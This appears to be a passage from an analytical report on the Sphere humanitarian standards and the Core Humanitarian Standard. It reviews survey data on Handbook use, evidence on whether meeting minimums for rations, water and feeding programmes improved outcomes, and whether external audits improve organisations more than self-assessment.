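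Where field use of the standards became systematic, somebody was usually coordinating it. In Tanzania, UNHCR held regular meetings to review the NGOs' services in the camps. If an agency exceeded the Sphere level in one sector, UNHCR encouraged it to cut back so that money could go to sectors that were lagging. That kind of use depends on one body having influence over all the agencies in a place, and a single pilot NGO does not have that influence.

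Sphere seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to the Communication Initiative, the piloting later concentrated on five countries: the Democratic Republic of Congo, El Salvador, Honduras, India and Nicaragua. In each country, Sphere signed a memorandum with a committee of NGOs, government bodies and other agencies working there, and the committee promised to use the standards.

### Since the evaluation

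Later figures on use come mostly from Sphere itself. In March and April 2016, Sphere (2016) ran an online survey in Arabic, English, French and Spanish, advertised through its own website, newsletter and social media. Of the 2,808 responses, from people in 149 countries, 88% rated the Handbook extremely or very useful, and 74% had used it within the previous six months. Sphere cautions that these figures describe its own audience. A newsletter's subscribers are even less typical of aid workers than the people who answered Columbia's questionnaire in 2003, so the figures do not show that uptake rose between the two surveys.

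The survey is more useful for showing how committed readers use the book. They used the standards and indicators more than the key actions and guidance notes, though the guidance notes explain when a number should change. Only 53% had ever used the Humanitarian Charter, the statement of rights at the front of the book. The figure was 57% for the Core Standards, which covered how an agency should work with the people it serves and which Sphere expected everyone to read alongside the technical chapters. The evaluators had noticed in Angola that the figures were more widely known than the reasoning behind them, and the survey found a similar pattern even among people keen enough to answer questions about the Handbook.

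Sphere's readers also used the Handbook to prepare for disasters. According to Sphere's *Turning humanitarian principles into action*, a summary of the same survey, 66% had used it in responding to a crisis, 60% in preparing for one and 33% in recovery. People new to the work relied on it too. About 45% of the Arabic-speaking respondents had less than five years' experience, and many of them were probably working on the war in Syria. Nearly 60% of that group had opened the Handbook in the past month, compared with 43% of respondents overall.

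Elrha, a charity that funds humanitarian research, commissioned a smaller survey from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) ahead of the 2018 edition (Frison and Blanchet, 2017, *Survey on the Knowledge, Use, Structure and Content of the Sphere Handbook*). Sphere collaborated on it. According to the full report (LSHTM, 2017), 247 people answered the question about which sections they knew, and 245 answered the question about what got in the way of using them.

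In 2023 Sphere repeated its user survey in eleven languages. It told participants that it wanted more responses than in 2016, from more diverse humanitarian actors, and planned to analyse the answers in 2024.

Sphere also reviewed its 2021 to 2025 strategy at the halfway point, drawing on about 60 informants, including its staff, board members, donors, NGOs and academics. According to the *Mid-Term Strategic Review*, anyone can download the Handbook for free, translate it and teach it, which spreads the standards widely but makes it "nearly impossible" to track what people do with them. Evidence of impact has remained mostly anecdotal. The review recommended looking into a self-assessment for organisations that use Sphere, and promised two targeted evaluations and a broader impact study by 2025.

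Sphere can count only the supply of its standards. The 2018 Handbook was available in 24 languages by the end of 2023. Sphere's *Annual Report 2023* lists 38,705 downloads from its website that year, 5,298 printed Handbooks shipped, 145 listed trainers and 78 focal points, which are organisations that promote the standards in their own country or region. Print shipments were not far below the average of about 6,000 copies a year in the Handbook's first years, although most readers now use the free electronic file. Online use may have fallen. The interactive Handbook, which also carries standards from Sphere's partner organisations, had more than 150,000 consultations in 2021 and 2022 combined and 44,318 in 2023. Sphere does not define a consultation in either of the documents that give these figures, so the drop could reflect a change in counting.

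These totals do not separate readers in head offices from readers in camps, the division that mattered most in 2003. Sphere reports that it can deal with a few hundred international organisations fairly easily, but still struggles to reach the tens of thousands of local and national ones because of their number, language barriers and mistrust of ideas from the Global North.

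## Did people in crises receive better aid?

Sphere's management committee wanted the Columbia evaluation to show whether the standards had improved the quality of aid and, ultimately, the lives of people in disasters. Van Dyke and Waldman replied that they could not measure this. Other researchers have produced better evidence on parts of the question, but nobody has settled it.

Sphere can have improved people's lives only if people do better where relief reaches the minimums than where it falls short, and if agencies reach the minimums more often because of Sphere. Epidemiologists have tested the first condition in refugee camps, with mixed results. There is little evidence on the second beyond the opinions of aid workers.

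### Why the evaluators could not measure the effect

To measure what a standard changed, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. *Assessing the impact of humanitarian assistance in the health sector* (Roberts and Hofmann, 2004) describes two ways of doing this for an aid programme. Evaluators can compare people who received the aid with similar people who did not, or compare the same people before and after the aid.

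Aid before and after Sphere was hard to compare. Van Dyke and Waldman found that few agencies had tracked the results of earlier relief operations, and they doubted that any surviving records would match newer ones. Crises happening at the same time were just as hard to compare because each had its own politics, geography, budget and mix of agencies. Agencies also cannot ethically leave some refugees without water to create a control group. And Sphere's influence had spread too widely for a clean comparison. The Angolan manager who recited its water indicators without having heard of Sphere, for example, would have been counted as working without it.

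If the team had overcome these problems and found that aid was better in 2003 than in 1996, it still could not have determined how much of the improvement was due to Sphere, even with more data of the same kind. Sphere was one of 18 quality tools in use among the European Commission's partners, and in the same years UNICEF, the University of Wisconsin and others each trained hundreds of field workers in emergency relief.

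Agencies' own project reports rarely showed whether aid had improved people's health. ODI reviewed 15 final reports that the US State Department's refugee bureau received in 2003, all on projects that had promised to improve health. Six gave no health measure at all. Three had set health goals but reported only activities, such as consultations given or tons of food distributed. Only four could show a benefit, and three more had probably produced one. In eastern Congo, more than 20 NGOs ran health services with American or European money in 2000 and 2001, and according to the US disaster office, two of them could show that people's health had improved. Projects that could not show a benefit may still have had one. Cost does not seem to have been the obstacle to documenting results, since staff from three of the four projects that showed a benefit thought they had spent very little of the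 budget on it, perhaps under 2%.

### What aid workers believed

The evaluators had no direct measure of whether aid had improved, so they asked for opinions. Of the 434 respondents who knew Sphere, 327 (75.3%) thought it had improved the quality of aid. Four (0.9%) thought it had made aid worse, 14 saw no effect and 71 were not sure. The questionnaire also listed nine aspects of relief work, such as coordination, emergency response and the competence of NGOs, and asked how each had changed since the respondent entered the field. Between 63% and 83% saw an improvement in each, and roughly half rated Sphere's part in it at seven or more out of ten. Opinion was still favourable in the survey that Frison and colleagues ran before the 2018 edition, in which over 70% of 355 professionals agreed that the Handbook was likely to improve the quality of aid.

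These figures are weak evidence. People who cared about Sphere were the most likely to answer, and aid workers can see how many taps a camp has but seldom see its death rate, and never see how the same camp would have fared without the Handbook. Respondents also seem to have scored Sphere partly out of general goodwill. The evaluators thought it still needed guidelines on the communities living around refugee camps, yet 42% of respondents gave it seven or more out of ten for getting those communities more involved. One independent consultant in Ireland wrote that the impact was "unknown, and probably exaggerated by exponents".

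The opinions are still some evidence. If the standards had plainly damaged most relief operations, more than four people out of 434 would probably have noticed. Van Dyke and Waldman argued that perceptions matter in themselves, but admitted that they could not tell whether the improvement was real. ODI wrote more bluntly in the same year that there was "no evidence" of better relief. Nobody had measured whether relief improved, so this was not a finding that Sphere had no effect.

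### The Tanzanian ration

Tanzania was a good place for the standards to work, because UNHCR used Sphere's levels to coordinate the agencies in the camps. But a few months before the evaluators arrived, the food ration had dropped from 2,100 kilocalories per person per day to 1,200. By the time they visited, it had risen to 1,450, which is 69% of Sphere's indicator.

A ration below 2,100 kilocalories can still meet the standard, which says that food aid should bridge the gap between what people need and what they can get for themselves. Refugees with fields or jobs could manage on less. But refugees in these camps could not grow enough food, or buy and barter for enough outside, to close the gap. In focus groups, they complained that they could not move about freely and had no land to cultivate. One said, "The food we are given is not enough for the small chicken." Everyone the team interviewed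 agreed that the ration was too small, and nearly everyone blamed a lack of money.

Lack of money was also the most common reason survey respondents gave for failing to meet Sphere standards. Of the 434 respondents, 54.4% had tried and failed to reach a standard or indicator, and 64.4% of those blamed lack of funds. Others mentioned insecurity, politics, the terrain, too little time or staff, or a standard that did not suit the place. The UN's humanitarian coordination office reported the same problem in Liberia, where agencies had designed their programmes around Sphere and then received little money while the fighting got worse. In parts of Sudan, all the agencies working on a problem had fewer resources between them than Sphere's minimum required.

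The standards may still have been useful in these places. With an agreed figure of 2,100, aid workers could say exactly how far short the ration was and ask donors for the difference. Of the 434, about 23% said Sphere had brought their programmes more money, 27% had seen no effect and 40% did not know. One aid worker in Angola believed conditions there would have been even worse without Sphere, but nobody could check this.

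International humanitarian funding has shrunk by almost a third since 2023, including a 20% drop in 2025, according to the European Commission's summary of the *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026*. Concern Worldwide's *What communities have taught us about effective and accountable humanitarian aid* (2026) reports that in Chad, where nearly seven million people needed aid in 2025, the response plan had received 21% of its funding by October. If a shortage of money was the main reason agencies missed standards in 2003, they have probably missed more of them lately, however well their staff know the Handbook.

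### Did people get more say?

Every technical chapter of the first Handbook had a standard that people affected by a disaster should be able to help design and run the programme. Of the 434 respondents who knew Sphere, 336 (77%) had worked on a response that involved affected people. Only 36.9% of those 336 gave Sphere any credit for this. For many of them, "involvement" meant consulting people before an assessment or survey, which is much less than Sphere intended.

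The evaluation's figures allow a rough comparison that Van Dyke and Waldman did not make. Of the 581 respondents, 438 had worked on a response of this kind. Subtracting the 336 who knew Sphere leaves 102 of the 147 who knew little or nothing about it, or 69%, which is eight points lower than the share among those who knew it. In samples of this size, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty. Those who knew Sphere were also more often based in offices than at project sites, so even a real gap might have another cause.

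Refugees in the Tanzanian focus groups thought they had little say. They wanted representatives at the level where officials made camp policy, and they wanted some of the jobs that went to Tanzanians. One refugee said, "We get what we are given," and explained that refugees often did not know what they were entitled to. Telling people what they could expect had been one of the founders' main aims.

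Ten years later, Featherstone (2013), a consultant working for Christian Aid, Save the Children and HAP, the body that grew out of the ombudsman project, made the most direct attempt to connect accountability with results. For *Improving impact*, he studied 11 villages, six in Kenya and five in Myanmar, and met 379 people. He first used HAP's standard to rate how well each project shared information, involved villagers and handled complaints. Then he asked groups of villagers whether and how these arrangements had changed the project.

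Children in one Myanmar village found their library hard to use because it was near the monastery. They suggested moving it to the middle of the village, Save the Children agreed, and more children could then use it. In Kenya, a contractor building a dam told villagers to rent a house for him. They checked with the local charity running the project, which said it had already paid him for housing. People in 10 of the 11 villages thought such arrangements would help the project last, and people in 9 thought information had helped the work along or got people involved.

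Featherstone had meant to include villages without any accountability arrangements so that he could isolate the effect of such arrangements, but every village had some. The Kenyan comparison villages had already been through a participatory planning exercise, and the ones in Myanmar lacked only a formal complaints procedure, which the villagers cared about less than informal ones. He was therefore comparing stronger arrangements with weaker ones, and he did not find the numerical scores compelling. He also thought aid recipients had probably answered too kindly, and he noticed some deference when the village chief was in the room. The commissioning agencies wanted evidence to promote accountability, and all 11 villages had long-term development projects rather than emergency relief. The library story makes it plausible that listening to people improves a project, but the study cannot show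 how often this happens or by how much. Featherstone wanted someone to repeat the study in an emergency where several agencies worked in different ways.

Surveys of aid recipients are a check on what agencies believe about themselves. Featherstone reproduces one that ALNAP published in 2012, covering 1,104 people who had received aid in Haiti, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Pakistan and Uganda in 2009 and 2010. It asked whether agencies had consulted them, explained their plans, let them complain and changed anything as a result. On every question the dissatisfied clearly outnumbered the satisfied, a decade after the first full Handbook appeared. There was no earlier survey for comparison, so things may have been worse before. More recently Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that interviews people in crises, held more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries over two years to find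 out what people wanted from aid. Both surveys had other purposes, but surveys on that scale could test a standard if researchers could match each answer to an agency and each agency to its record, such as its audit scores.

### Feeding programmes

Programmes that treat severely malnourished children have the best routine data on outcomes. Staff record whether each child recovers, dies or defaults, meaning that the family stops coming. Sphere's thresholds are more than 75% for recovery, less than 15% for default and less than 10% for death.

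Ethiopian researchers often use the thresholds. *Treatment outcomes among children admitted stabilization centers in Eastern Ethiopia* covers three public hospitals. *Predictors of time to recovery from uncomplicated severe acute malnutrition among children* covers children without complications in the same part of the country. *Time to Recovery From Severe Acute Malnutrition and Its Predictors Among Children* covers referral hospitals in the Amhara region from 2020 to 2023.

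| | Recovered | Defaulted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere's acceptable range | over 75% | under 15% | under 10% |
| Three eastern hospitals | 70.7% | 17.8% | 5.9% |
| Eastern Ethiopia, uncomplicated cases | 89.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| Amhara referral hospitals | 60.6% | 17.1% | 13.5% |

The programme for uncomplicated cases did best, as expected, because the sickest children go to hospital. When a hospital falls short of a threshold, the reason may therefore be how sick its patients are as much as the quality of its care. Good results on these three measures can also hide other problems. The programme with 89.6% recovery kept children in treatment for more than seven weeks on average, which Sphere treats as alarming.

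Pooling the studies does not settle whether Ethiopia meets the standard. *Recovery Rate of Under‐Five Children From Severe Acute Malnutrition and Its Predictors* puts the national recovery rate at 71.4%, below the standard. *Relapse Burden of Severe Acute Malnutrition Post‐Recovery Using SPHERE Performance Indicators* combines eight studies and puts it at 79.2%, above the standard. The second analysis also estimates that 19.4% of children relapsed after finishing treatment, although results varied widely between studies. A programme can therefore meet the recovery standard even if many of the children it treats later relapse.

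All these studies compare a programme's results with a fixed threshold, and none compares programmes that use Sphere with programmes that do not. A health ministry can use them to identify hospitals that need attention, but they cannot show that the thresholds improved any hospital. If some hospitals began reporting against the thresholds earlier than others, researchers might be able to test this with existing records by checking whether recovery rates changed at each starting date.

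### Water and deaths in camps

The research on water tests whether Sphere's minimums are good for people, not whether Sphere made agencies meet them. In *A Systematic Review of the Amount of Water per Person per Day* (2015), De Buck, Borra and colleagues searched three databases for studies linking a specific quantity of water to health in disasters or refugee camps. Of 3,630 records, six studies qualified. All were observational, and the team rated the evidence very low in quality.

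The studies mostly found less diarrhoea in households that used more water. In one Ghanaian camp, households with diarrhoea used 31 litres per person per day and the others used 42. In a Kenyan camp the figures were 16 and 22. The results of a study in Malawi are less clear. Among young children there, diarrhoea became less common as households used more water, from 670 cases per thousand at 10 to 15 litres down to 250 above 30 litres. But households that used less than 10 litres reported only 260, almost the same as those using the most. Small numbers or uncounted water might explain that.

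Deaths matter more than diarrhoea, and one large study counted them. Spiegel, Sheik and colleagues (2002), in *Health programmes and policies associated with decreased mortality in displaced people*, collected three months of mortality data from each of 51 camps in seven countries between 1998 and 2000. The camps held about 678,000 people and were past the emergency phase. De Buck and colleagues give the comparison by quantity of water:

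| Water per person per day | Camps | Death rate under age five, relative to camps above 20 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 litres | 12 | 5.3 times |
| 15 to 20 litres | 12 | 5.2 times |
| Over 20 litres | 27 | 1 |

The results are awkward for Sphere because camps that met its 15-litre water indicator but stayed below 20 litres had about the same death rate among young children as camps that missed it. The rate was lower only in camps above 20 litres, which is UNHCR's figure. The estimates are very uncertain, since the rate in either of the lower groups could be as little as 1.5 times or as much as 18 or 19 times the rate in camps above 20 litres. For people of all ages, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Spiegel and colleagues concluded that camps past the emergency phase need their own minimum indicators.

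The researchers compared different camps at one point in time, so other differences between the camps may explain the results. Camps closer to the fighting or further from a referral hospital had higher death rates overall, and newer camps had higher death rates and fewer health workers. A camp short of water may well be short of other things. The researchers used a regression with 18 variables to separate these influences, but 51 camps is a small sample for that many variables.

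Older data from the Rwandan crisis show the same difficulty in more detail. *A Look Back at an Ongoing Problem* (Kernéis, Guerin and colleagues, 2009) compares conditions in 11 camps that had dysentery outbreaks between 1993 and 1995 with the minimums that Sphere later adopted. In some camps, better conditions went with less disease, as expected. Lumashi in Tanzania had 15 litres of water per person and 20 people to a latrine, and 9% of its residents caught dysentery. Kibumba, near Goma, began with about a litre of safe water per person and 500 people to a latrine, and 39% fell ill.

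Other camps did not fit the pattern. Kashusha had only two litres per person and a rate of 6%, while Nzangwa had 20 litres and a rate of 31%. This may be partly because Nzangwa had too few latrines and a ration of 1,400 kilocalories, whereas the agencies had laid Kashusha out well and it had shelter for everyone, medical care and a ration of about 2,000 kilocalories. The litre figures for Goma are also misleading, because they leave out the water refugees fetched from the lake and streams. Kernéis and colleagues tried to build a statistical model of the causes but gave up because the data were too uneven. The outbreaks happened before Sphere existed, so at best they could have shown whether its numbers were right.

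Following the same camps over many years would avoid some of these problems. *Integrated primary health care services in two protracted refugee camp settings* does this for two camps on the border between Thailand and Myanmar from 2000 to 2018, and compares three water and sanitation indicators with Sphere's. Services changed in both camps at the same time, so the researchers combined the two camps' figures. Neither camp can therefore serve as a comparison to show what would have happened without those changes.

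### What proof would take

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) ran a health programme in Katana, a health zone in eastern Congo with 345,000 mostly rural residents. Deaths there fell while mortality in the surrounding provinces rose slightly, which comes closer to proof than any research on Sphere. In December 2000 the IRC began supplying Katana's clinics with drugs, training and medical supervision. It also improved water and hygiene in the villages with the most cholera, vaccinated children against measles and gave vouchers to the poorest families.

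The IRC had a baseline because it surveyed households before the programme began, and found 4.9 deaths per thousand people per month. It assumed a normal rate of 1.5, so the excess was 3.4. It repeated the surveys, five in all between 1999 and 2002. Six to twelve months after the start, the rate was 2.8, and the excess had fallen by about 60%, to 1.3. In the second year the rate was 1.9, and the excess had fallen by about another 70%, to 0.4.

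A fall in deaths could have had other causes, so the IRC looked for signs that the clinics were responsible. Malaria and diarrhoea, which had been the main reported causes of death, made up 70% of the treatments in the clinics, and their share of deaths declined. In November 2001, 60% of residents who had recently had a fever had gone to a clinic. The main other explanation is that the war was dying down, but according to the IRC the violence did not drop sharply until 2002. If so, the fall in deaths in 2001 is better evidence for the programme than the fall in 2002.

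From these numbers the IRC calculated a cost of $227 per death averted in the first year and $132 over two years, including overheads and managers' salaries. Canada's aid agency at the time tried to fund only health and food projects that would avert a death for every $300. The IRC's calculation assumes the programme caused the whole decline. If half of the first-year decline would have happened anyway, the first-year cost doubles to $454 per death averted, and the programme misses the Canadian target.

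ODI's three tests for a causal claim come from a longer checklist by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, and Roberts and Hofmann applied the full checklist to Katana. The fall in mortality was large, followed the intervention and had a plausible biological explanation. The IRC's two other health programmes in the region had similar but smaller falls. Against a causal link, there was no sign that mortality fell in proportion to the amount of treatment, nobody had run an experiment, and about one clinic visit per resident per year seemed low for so large an effect. Roberts and Hofmann could not rule out other explanations, and concluded that the IRC "probably did contribute" to the fall.

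That verdict concerns a programme with good data, a single organisation in charge and a defined population. Testing Sphere would require all of these and more, because a standard changes how agencies work rather than providing a service itself. Researchers would need similar camps or districts with similar budgets, and mortality surveys in each. Agencies would introduce Sphere training and monitoring in some places first and in the rest a year or two later. Nobody would go without aid, and researchers could compare the places using the standard with those still waiting for it. The pilot with 18 NGOs could have been designed this way, but the project office did not even monitor what those agencies did.

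Poor surveys would make such a study unreliable. ODI describes a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of more than 120 nutrition surveys from the Ethiopian famine of 1999 and 2000. Surveyors tried to sample the population properly in only 67 of them, and six of those met the usual requirements for sampling method and sample size. The 67 surveys found that 12% of children were malnourished, while 16 quick assessments without proper sampling found 32%. An agency that used a quick assessment as its baseline and a proper survey at the end could report a large fall in malnutrition even if its aid had made no difference.

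### How much is known

The firmest finding is that people often received less than the minimums, even where aid workers knew the minimums and wanted to meet them. The evaluators measured this directly in the Tanzanian camps, and more than half of the experienced users in the survey had encountered it. There is good evidence that lack of money was the most common reason, though it comes mainly from people who were asking donors for more funding.

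More water plausibly keeps more young children alive, though it is less certain that 15 litres is the right minimum. The villagers could say what had changed and why, which makes it plausible that accountability arrangements improve individual projects. The case that Sphere itself improved aid is weaker than both of these claims. It rests on the opinions of people who used the Handbook and on the reasonable guess that engineers build better water systems when they have a target.

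It is unknown whether fewer people died, fell ill or went hungry because of the standards. The evidence is consistent with either a large benefit or none.

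## Does outside checking change organisations more than self-assessment?

Organisational change is easier to measure than deaths or hunger. An assessor can score an agency against the CHS and score it again three years later. Since 2016 agencies have been able to score themselves or pay auditors to do it. Audited agencies get higher scores at later audits, but nobody has shown that they improve more than agencies that only assess themselves or agencies that do neither.

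CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 171 organisations that had completed some form of verification against the CHS by the end of 2024, fewer than half of those that had endorsed the standard.

### The three options

Under CHS Alliance's *CHS Quality Assurance Verification Scheme* (2022), an organisation can choose self-assessment, independent verification or certification. All three use the same 62 indicators.

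In a self-assessment, the organisation runs the whole exercise. A sample of staff answer an online survey on how well their employer carries out the key actions. An internal task force checks how far the organisation's policies cover the organisational responsibilities, and the staff member in charge (the focal point) enters the scores. Partners and communities also answer surveys. The focal point then writes a report and an improvement plan for senior managers to approve and the CHS Alliance to review. The Alliance checks that the organisation followed the process, but not the quality of the data. Alliance members then receive a letter and a stamp, with a disclaimer that the Alliance is "unable to endorse" the organisation's capacity or performance.

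The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI) carries out independent verification and is the only body the Alliance has approved to audit against the CHS. Its auditors first decide the scope of the audit and identify the main risks. They read the organisation's documents, interview staff at head office and choose a sample of country programmes. They visit some of these and examine others remotely, talking to local staff, partners and people who receive the aid. Then they compare the evidence from these sources and score each indicator. HQAI publishes a summary and gives the organisation a longer, private report. The organisation has three years to fix its most serious weaknesses.

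Certification starts with almost the same audit, but HQAI then grants or refuses a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return each year to check that the organisation still complies.

| | Self-assessment | Independent verification | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | The organisation | HQAI's auditors | HQAI's auditors |
| Who gives the scores | Staff and the focal point | HQAI's auditors | HQAI's auditors |
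| How often | Every two years | Every three years, with a progress report after 18 months | Every three years, with an audit in each year between |
| What the organisation may claim | That it has shown "formal commitment" to the CHS | That it has "a reasonable level of commitment" | That it "complies with" the CHS |

The scheme once had a fourth option, peer review, in which one agency assessed another. By 2019, only Mercy Malaysia had used this option, inviting COAST, a Bangladeshi NGO, to review it in 2017. The Alliance later dropped the option.

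### What a score means

HQAI scores every indicator from 0 to 4.

| Score | Meaning | Effect on a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation is not working towards the requirement | Major non-conformity: HQAI refuses the certificate or suspends it at once |
| 1 | It makes efforts, but not systematically | Minor non-conformity, which it must correct |
| 2 | Its efforts are systematic, but key points are missing | An observation only |
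| 3 | It meets the requirement everywhere and over time | Full conformity |
| 4 | It goes beyond the requirement in an exemplary way | None |

A single score of 0 prevents certification, whatever the other scores are. In independent verification, a 0 counts as a major weakness, but the organisation stays in the scheme while it works on the problem.

A score of 1 does not prevent certification if the organisation corrects the fault in time, so "complies with the CHS" is a weaker claim than it seems. At their first audits, certified organisations scored below 2 on average on handling complaints, the standard's fifth commitment. HQAI classes a score below 2 as non-conformity, but these organisations were still entitled to say that they complied with the standard.

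The scores also depend on judgement. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the scheme for the Alliance in 2019 and found that the framework did not define how to check each indicator and described the levels of the scale only in general terms. Outside bodies have since checked HQAI itself. It is accredited under ISO 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products and services, and it reports that an independent auditor found its internal controls well designed and in place. Neither check establishes that two auditors would give the same agency the same score. Data that HQAI and the Alliance published in 2024 offer some reassurance, since an organisation's scores had no detectable link with who had audited it, but the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect.

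### The 2024 impact study

The *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study*, an interim report from February 2024, is the main attempt to measure the effect of verification. An HQAI auditor, an HQAI quality assurance officer and an independent statistician wrote it, using scores from 104 self-assessments and 89 audit reports. Of the audit reports, 63 covered 26 certified organisations (26 first audits, 24 mid-term audits and 13 renewals), and 26 covered 17 independently verified organisations (17 first audits and 9 mid-term audits).

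Organisations that assessed themselves scored on average 20% higher than other organisations did in their first independent verification audits, and 10% higher than others did in their first certification audits. The gap was widest on complaints, where self-assessed scores were 39% and 25% higher respectively.

Audited organisations' average scores rose between the first and mid-term audits, by 10% under independent verification and 4% under certification, and the average went up on all nine commitments. Complaints had the lowest score under all three options and at every stage, while coordination with other agencies had the highest.

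The study also combined the indicators into separate measures of accountability to people in crises, to partners and other agencies, and internally to staff and managers. It gives most results as percentages, which makes it hard to judge the differences on a scale of 0 to 4. But it states the self-assessment averages in points, so the other averages can be estimated from these. The figures are consistent only if "20% higher" means that the audit score was 20% lower than the self-assessment score.

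| Accountability to | Self-assessment | Verification, first audit | Verification, mid-term | Certification, first audit | Certification, mid-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in crises | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Partners and other agencies | 2.7 | just under 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Staff and managers | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Scores rose by two or three tenths of a point between audits. No group, including the organisations that scored themselves, reached 3 (full conformity) on any of the three measures. Accountability to people in crises, the main purpose of the CHS, had the lowest average.

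### Do organisations flatter themselves?

Some of the gap probably comes from organisations overrating themselves. Staff have reasons to speak well of their employer, and managers may expect them to. The self-assessed organisations also scored almost the same on all three forms of accountability, whereas auditors found clear differences between them. We would expect this if staff were giving a general impression instead of weighing each indicator.

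But the comparison is between different organisations as well as different methods, and it never sets an organisation's own score beside an auditor's. The self-assessed group also had a larger share of national NGOs, which scored themselves 21% higher than international ones did. HQAI and the Alliance suggest that national organisations may be closer to their communities, but the auditors found no such difference. They had audited only eight national organisations, so it is unclear whether national NGOs are better or just score themselves more generously.

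The methods differ too. For the self-assessments, the study used only the staff survey and the review of documents, and left out what partners and communities had said, which auditors always include. This could matter a great deal for complaints, since a written procedure can look fine to a policy reviewer but be unknown to the people it is for. Self-assessors also use a different scale, rating performance from "very poorly" to "outstandingly", while HQAI's levels describe how systematic the work is.

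Earlier figures did not show the gap. In 2018 the Alliance's analysis found similar patterns across the options, and a year later KPMG reported that average scores under each option were not far apart. The Alliance introduced a new self-assessment method in 2020, so the later gap may come partly from the new questionnaire. It may also come from a change in which organisations used each option.

People suspected bias in self-assessments even before the study. The independent consultant Schofield (2018), in *External Evaluation*, interviewed 65 people for the first outside review of the CHS Alliance, and several thought a self-assessment would always look biased. The Alliance's staff replied that any bias came from organisations misunderstanding the scoring grid, not from intent. Four members told him they had found the scoring difficult. Others thought some agencies were harder on themselves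 than an outsider would be.

A generous self-assessment may not matter much to an agency that wants to know what to fix. Self-assessments and audits both rank complaints last, so an organisation that relied on its own staff would still probably have started in the right place. But a donor or partner deciding whether to trust the organisation needs accurate scores as well as the right ranking, and self-assessment is a poor guide to the scores.

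### Do audits cause the improvement?

HQAI and the Alliance conclude that organisations that undergo outside audits address their weaknesses and improve, and they cite the rising scores as proof. HQAI's web summary, *Intermediary Impact Study* (2024), puts the finding under the heading "Verification Drives Improvement". A year earlier, HQAI had already announced that its audits had a demonstrated positive impact.

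There are good reasons to think audits help. An auditor who gives a score of 1 also issues a request for corrective action, so the organisation knows what is wrong and has to deal with it by a deadline. Scores rose on all nine commitments, which makes a fluke unlikely. Organisations in later audit cycles also had higher scores, and statistical analysis showed that chance alone would seldom produce such a pattern.

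Even if the result is not due to chance, it may have causes other than the audits. Every organisation in that analysis had been audited, so there was no unaudited group to compare them with. By its second audit cycle, an organisation has also had three more years to hire staff, write policies and work with the CHS, and the data cannot be used to separate the effect of repeated audits from the effect of time.

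Those years were unusual, particularly for complaints. In early 2018 the British media reported sexual misconduct by aid workers, and the whole sector came under pressure to show that people could report abuse safely. Schofield found 60 people on the waiting list for the Alliance's training for investigators. Unaudited agencies were probably improving their complaints systems too, and certified organisations improved most in their handling of complaints.

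The study also cannot show whether self-assessment brings about the same change. Only seven organisations had assessed themselves twice with the new method, too few to analyse, so the study could measure change only in the audited organisations. Its main purpose was to compare how much the three options change organisations, but it can compare only the scores organisations get under each.

Another problem with the averages is that the study seems to compare all 17 first audits under independent verification with the nine mid-term audits that followed. If nine organisations scored 2.4 at first and the other eight scored 1.9, the average would be 2.16. If only the nine came back for a mid-term audit and scored 2.4 again, the average would rise by 11% without any organisation improving. HQAI and the Alliance attribute a 1% fall in one of the scores for certified organisations at renewal to the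 smaller number of audits, which could also have produced a rise.

HQAI's later *Improvement of audit scores* makes a better version of this comparison by following 12 organisations from their first audit to their renewal three years later. Their scores rose by 13% on average, by 14.5% on indicators to do with sexual exploitation and abuse, and by 22% on complaints. Comparing the same organisations makes it much harder to explain the rise by who dropped out. But these 12 stayed in for the full cycle and may well have been the keenest. Of the 13 certified organisations that answered KPMG's survey in 2019, only nine planned to renew. The gain on complaints is also less impressive in points, since a 22% rise from their starting score of 1.6 would bring them to about 1.95, a little short of the 2 that HQAI counts as conformity.

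Organisations also choose their verification option, unless their donors insist on an audit, as Denmark's aid agency does for partners in fragile contexts. An agency whose directors care enough about accountability to pay for auditors might have improved without them. The study tried to allow for such differences by including size, budget, number of staff and location, none of which had a detectable link with scores. But it did not measure commitment. HQAI and the Alliance recognised this and planned a survey to measure how committed each organisation was.

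Scores can also rise because an organisation learns how audits work. By the second audit, staff know which documents the auditors will ask for and how to answer their questions well. This need not be cynical. If auditors find that an organisation has no complaints procedure, it can write one and its score will go up, but it takes longer to make a woman in a camp feel safe enough to use it. Some members told KPMG that certification focused too much on policies and procedures and too little on what communities thought. This is partly unfair, because auditors do interview communities, but the certified organisations complained that they did not get to hear what people had told the auditors.

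### Does the threat of losing a certificate matter?

The study found that independently verified organisations improved faster than certified ones, 10% against 4%. If organisations changed mainly because they risked losing a certificate, the certified ones should have improved faster, since verified organisations have no certificate to lose. The most likely reason for the difference is that the verified organisations started lower and had more room to improve.

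Certified organisations gained more on the nine commitments between the mid-term audit and the renewal than they had before the mid-term. HQAI and the Alliance suggest two reasons: improvement takes more than two years, and organisations try harder when their certificate is at stake. But on the three accountability measures, certified organisations gained roughly 8% to 12% before the mid-term and almost nothing afterwards. Since the study built both sets of figures from the same indicators, the timing is weak evidence for either explanation.

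The threat of losing a certificate may also deter organisations from seeking one. HQAI announces suspensions publicly, and people from every group that KPMG interviewed worried that this could put agencies off. Losing a point on a scale is a smaller risk than losing a certificate, and KPMG thought the lower risk might suit agencies still working towards the standard.

### What the organisations said

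Organisations that have been through verification mostly think it was worth it. KPMG's *CHS Alliance Verification Scheme* (2019), which drew on a spring 2019 survey of the Alliance's members and interviews across the sector, found a strong consensus that verification improved the quality of members' work, but "limited evidence" to support this. About 90% of the members that had completed a verification rated better quality and accountability as an important benefit, while fewer than half said the same of funding.

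The sample was small and friendly. KPMG gives the response rate as 56%, but 56 organisations out of 154 members is 36%. Forty of the replies came from members that had completed a verification, and only three of those had most recently used independent verification, which is far too few to compare it with the other options.

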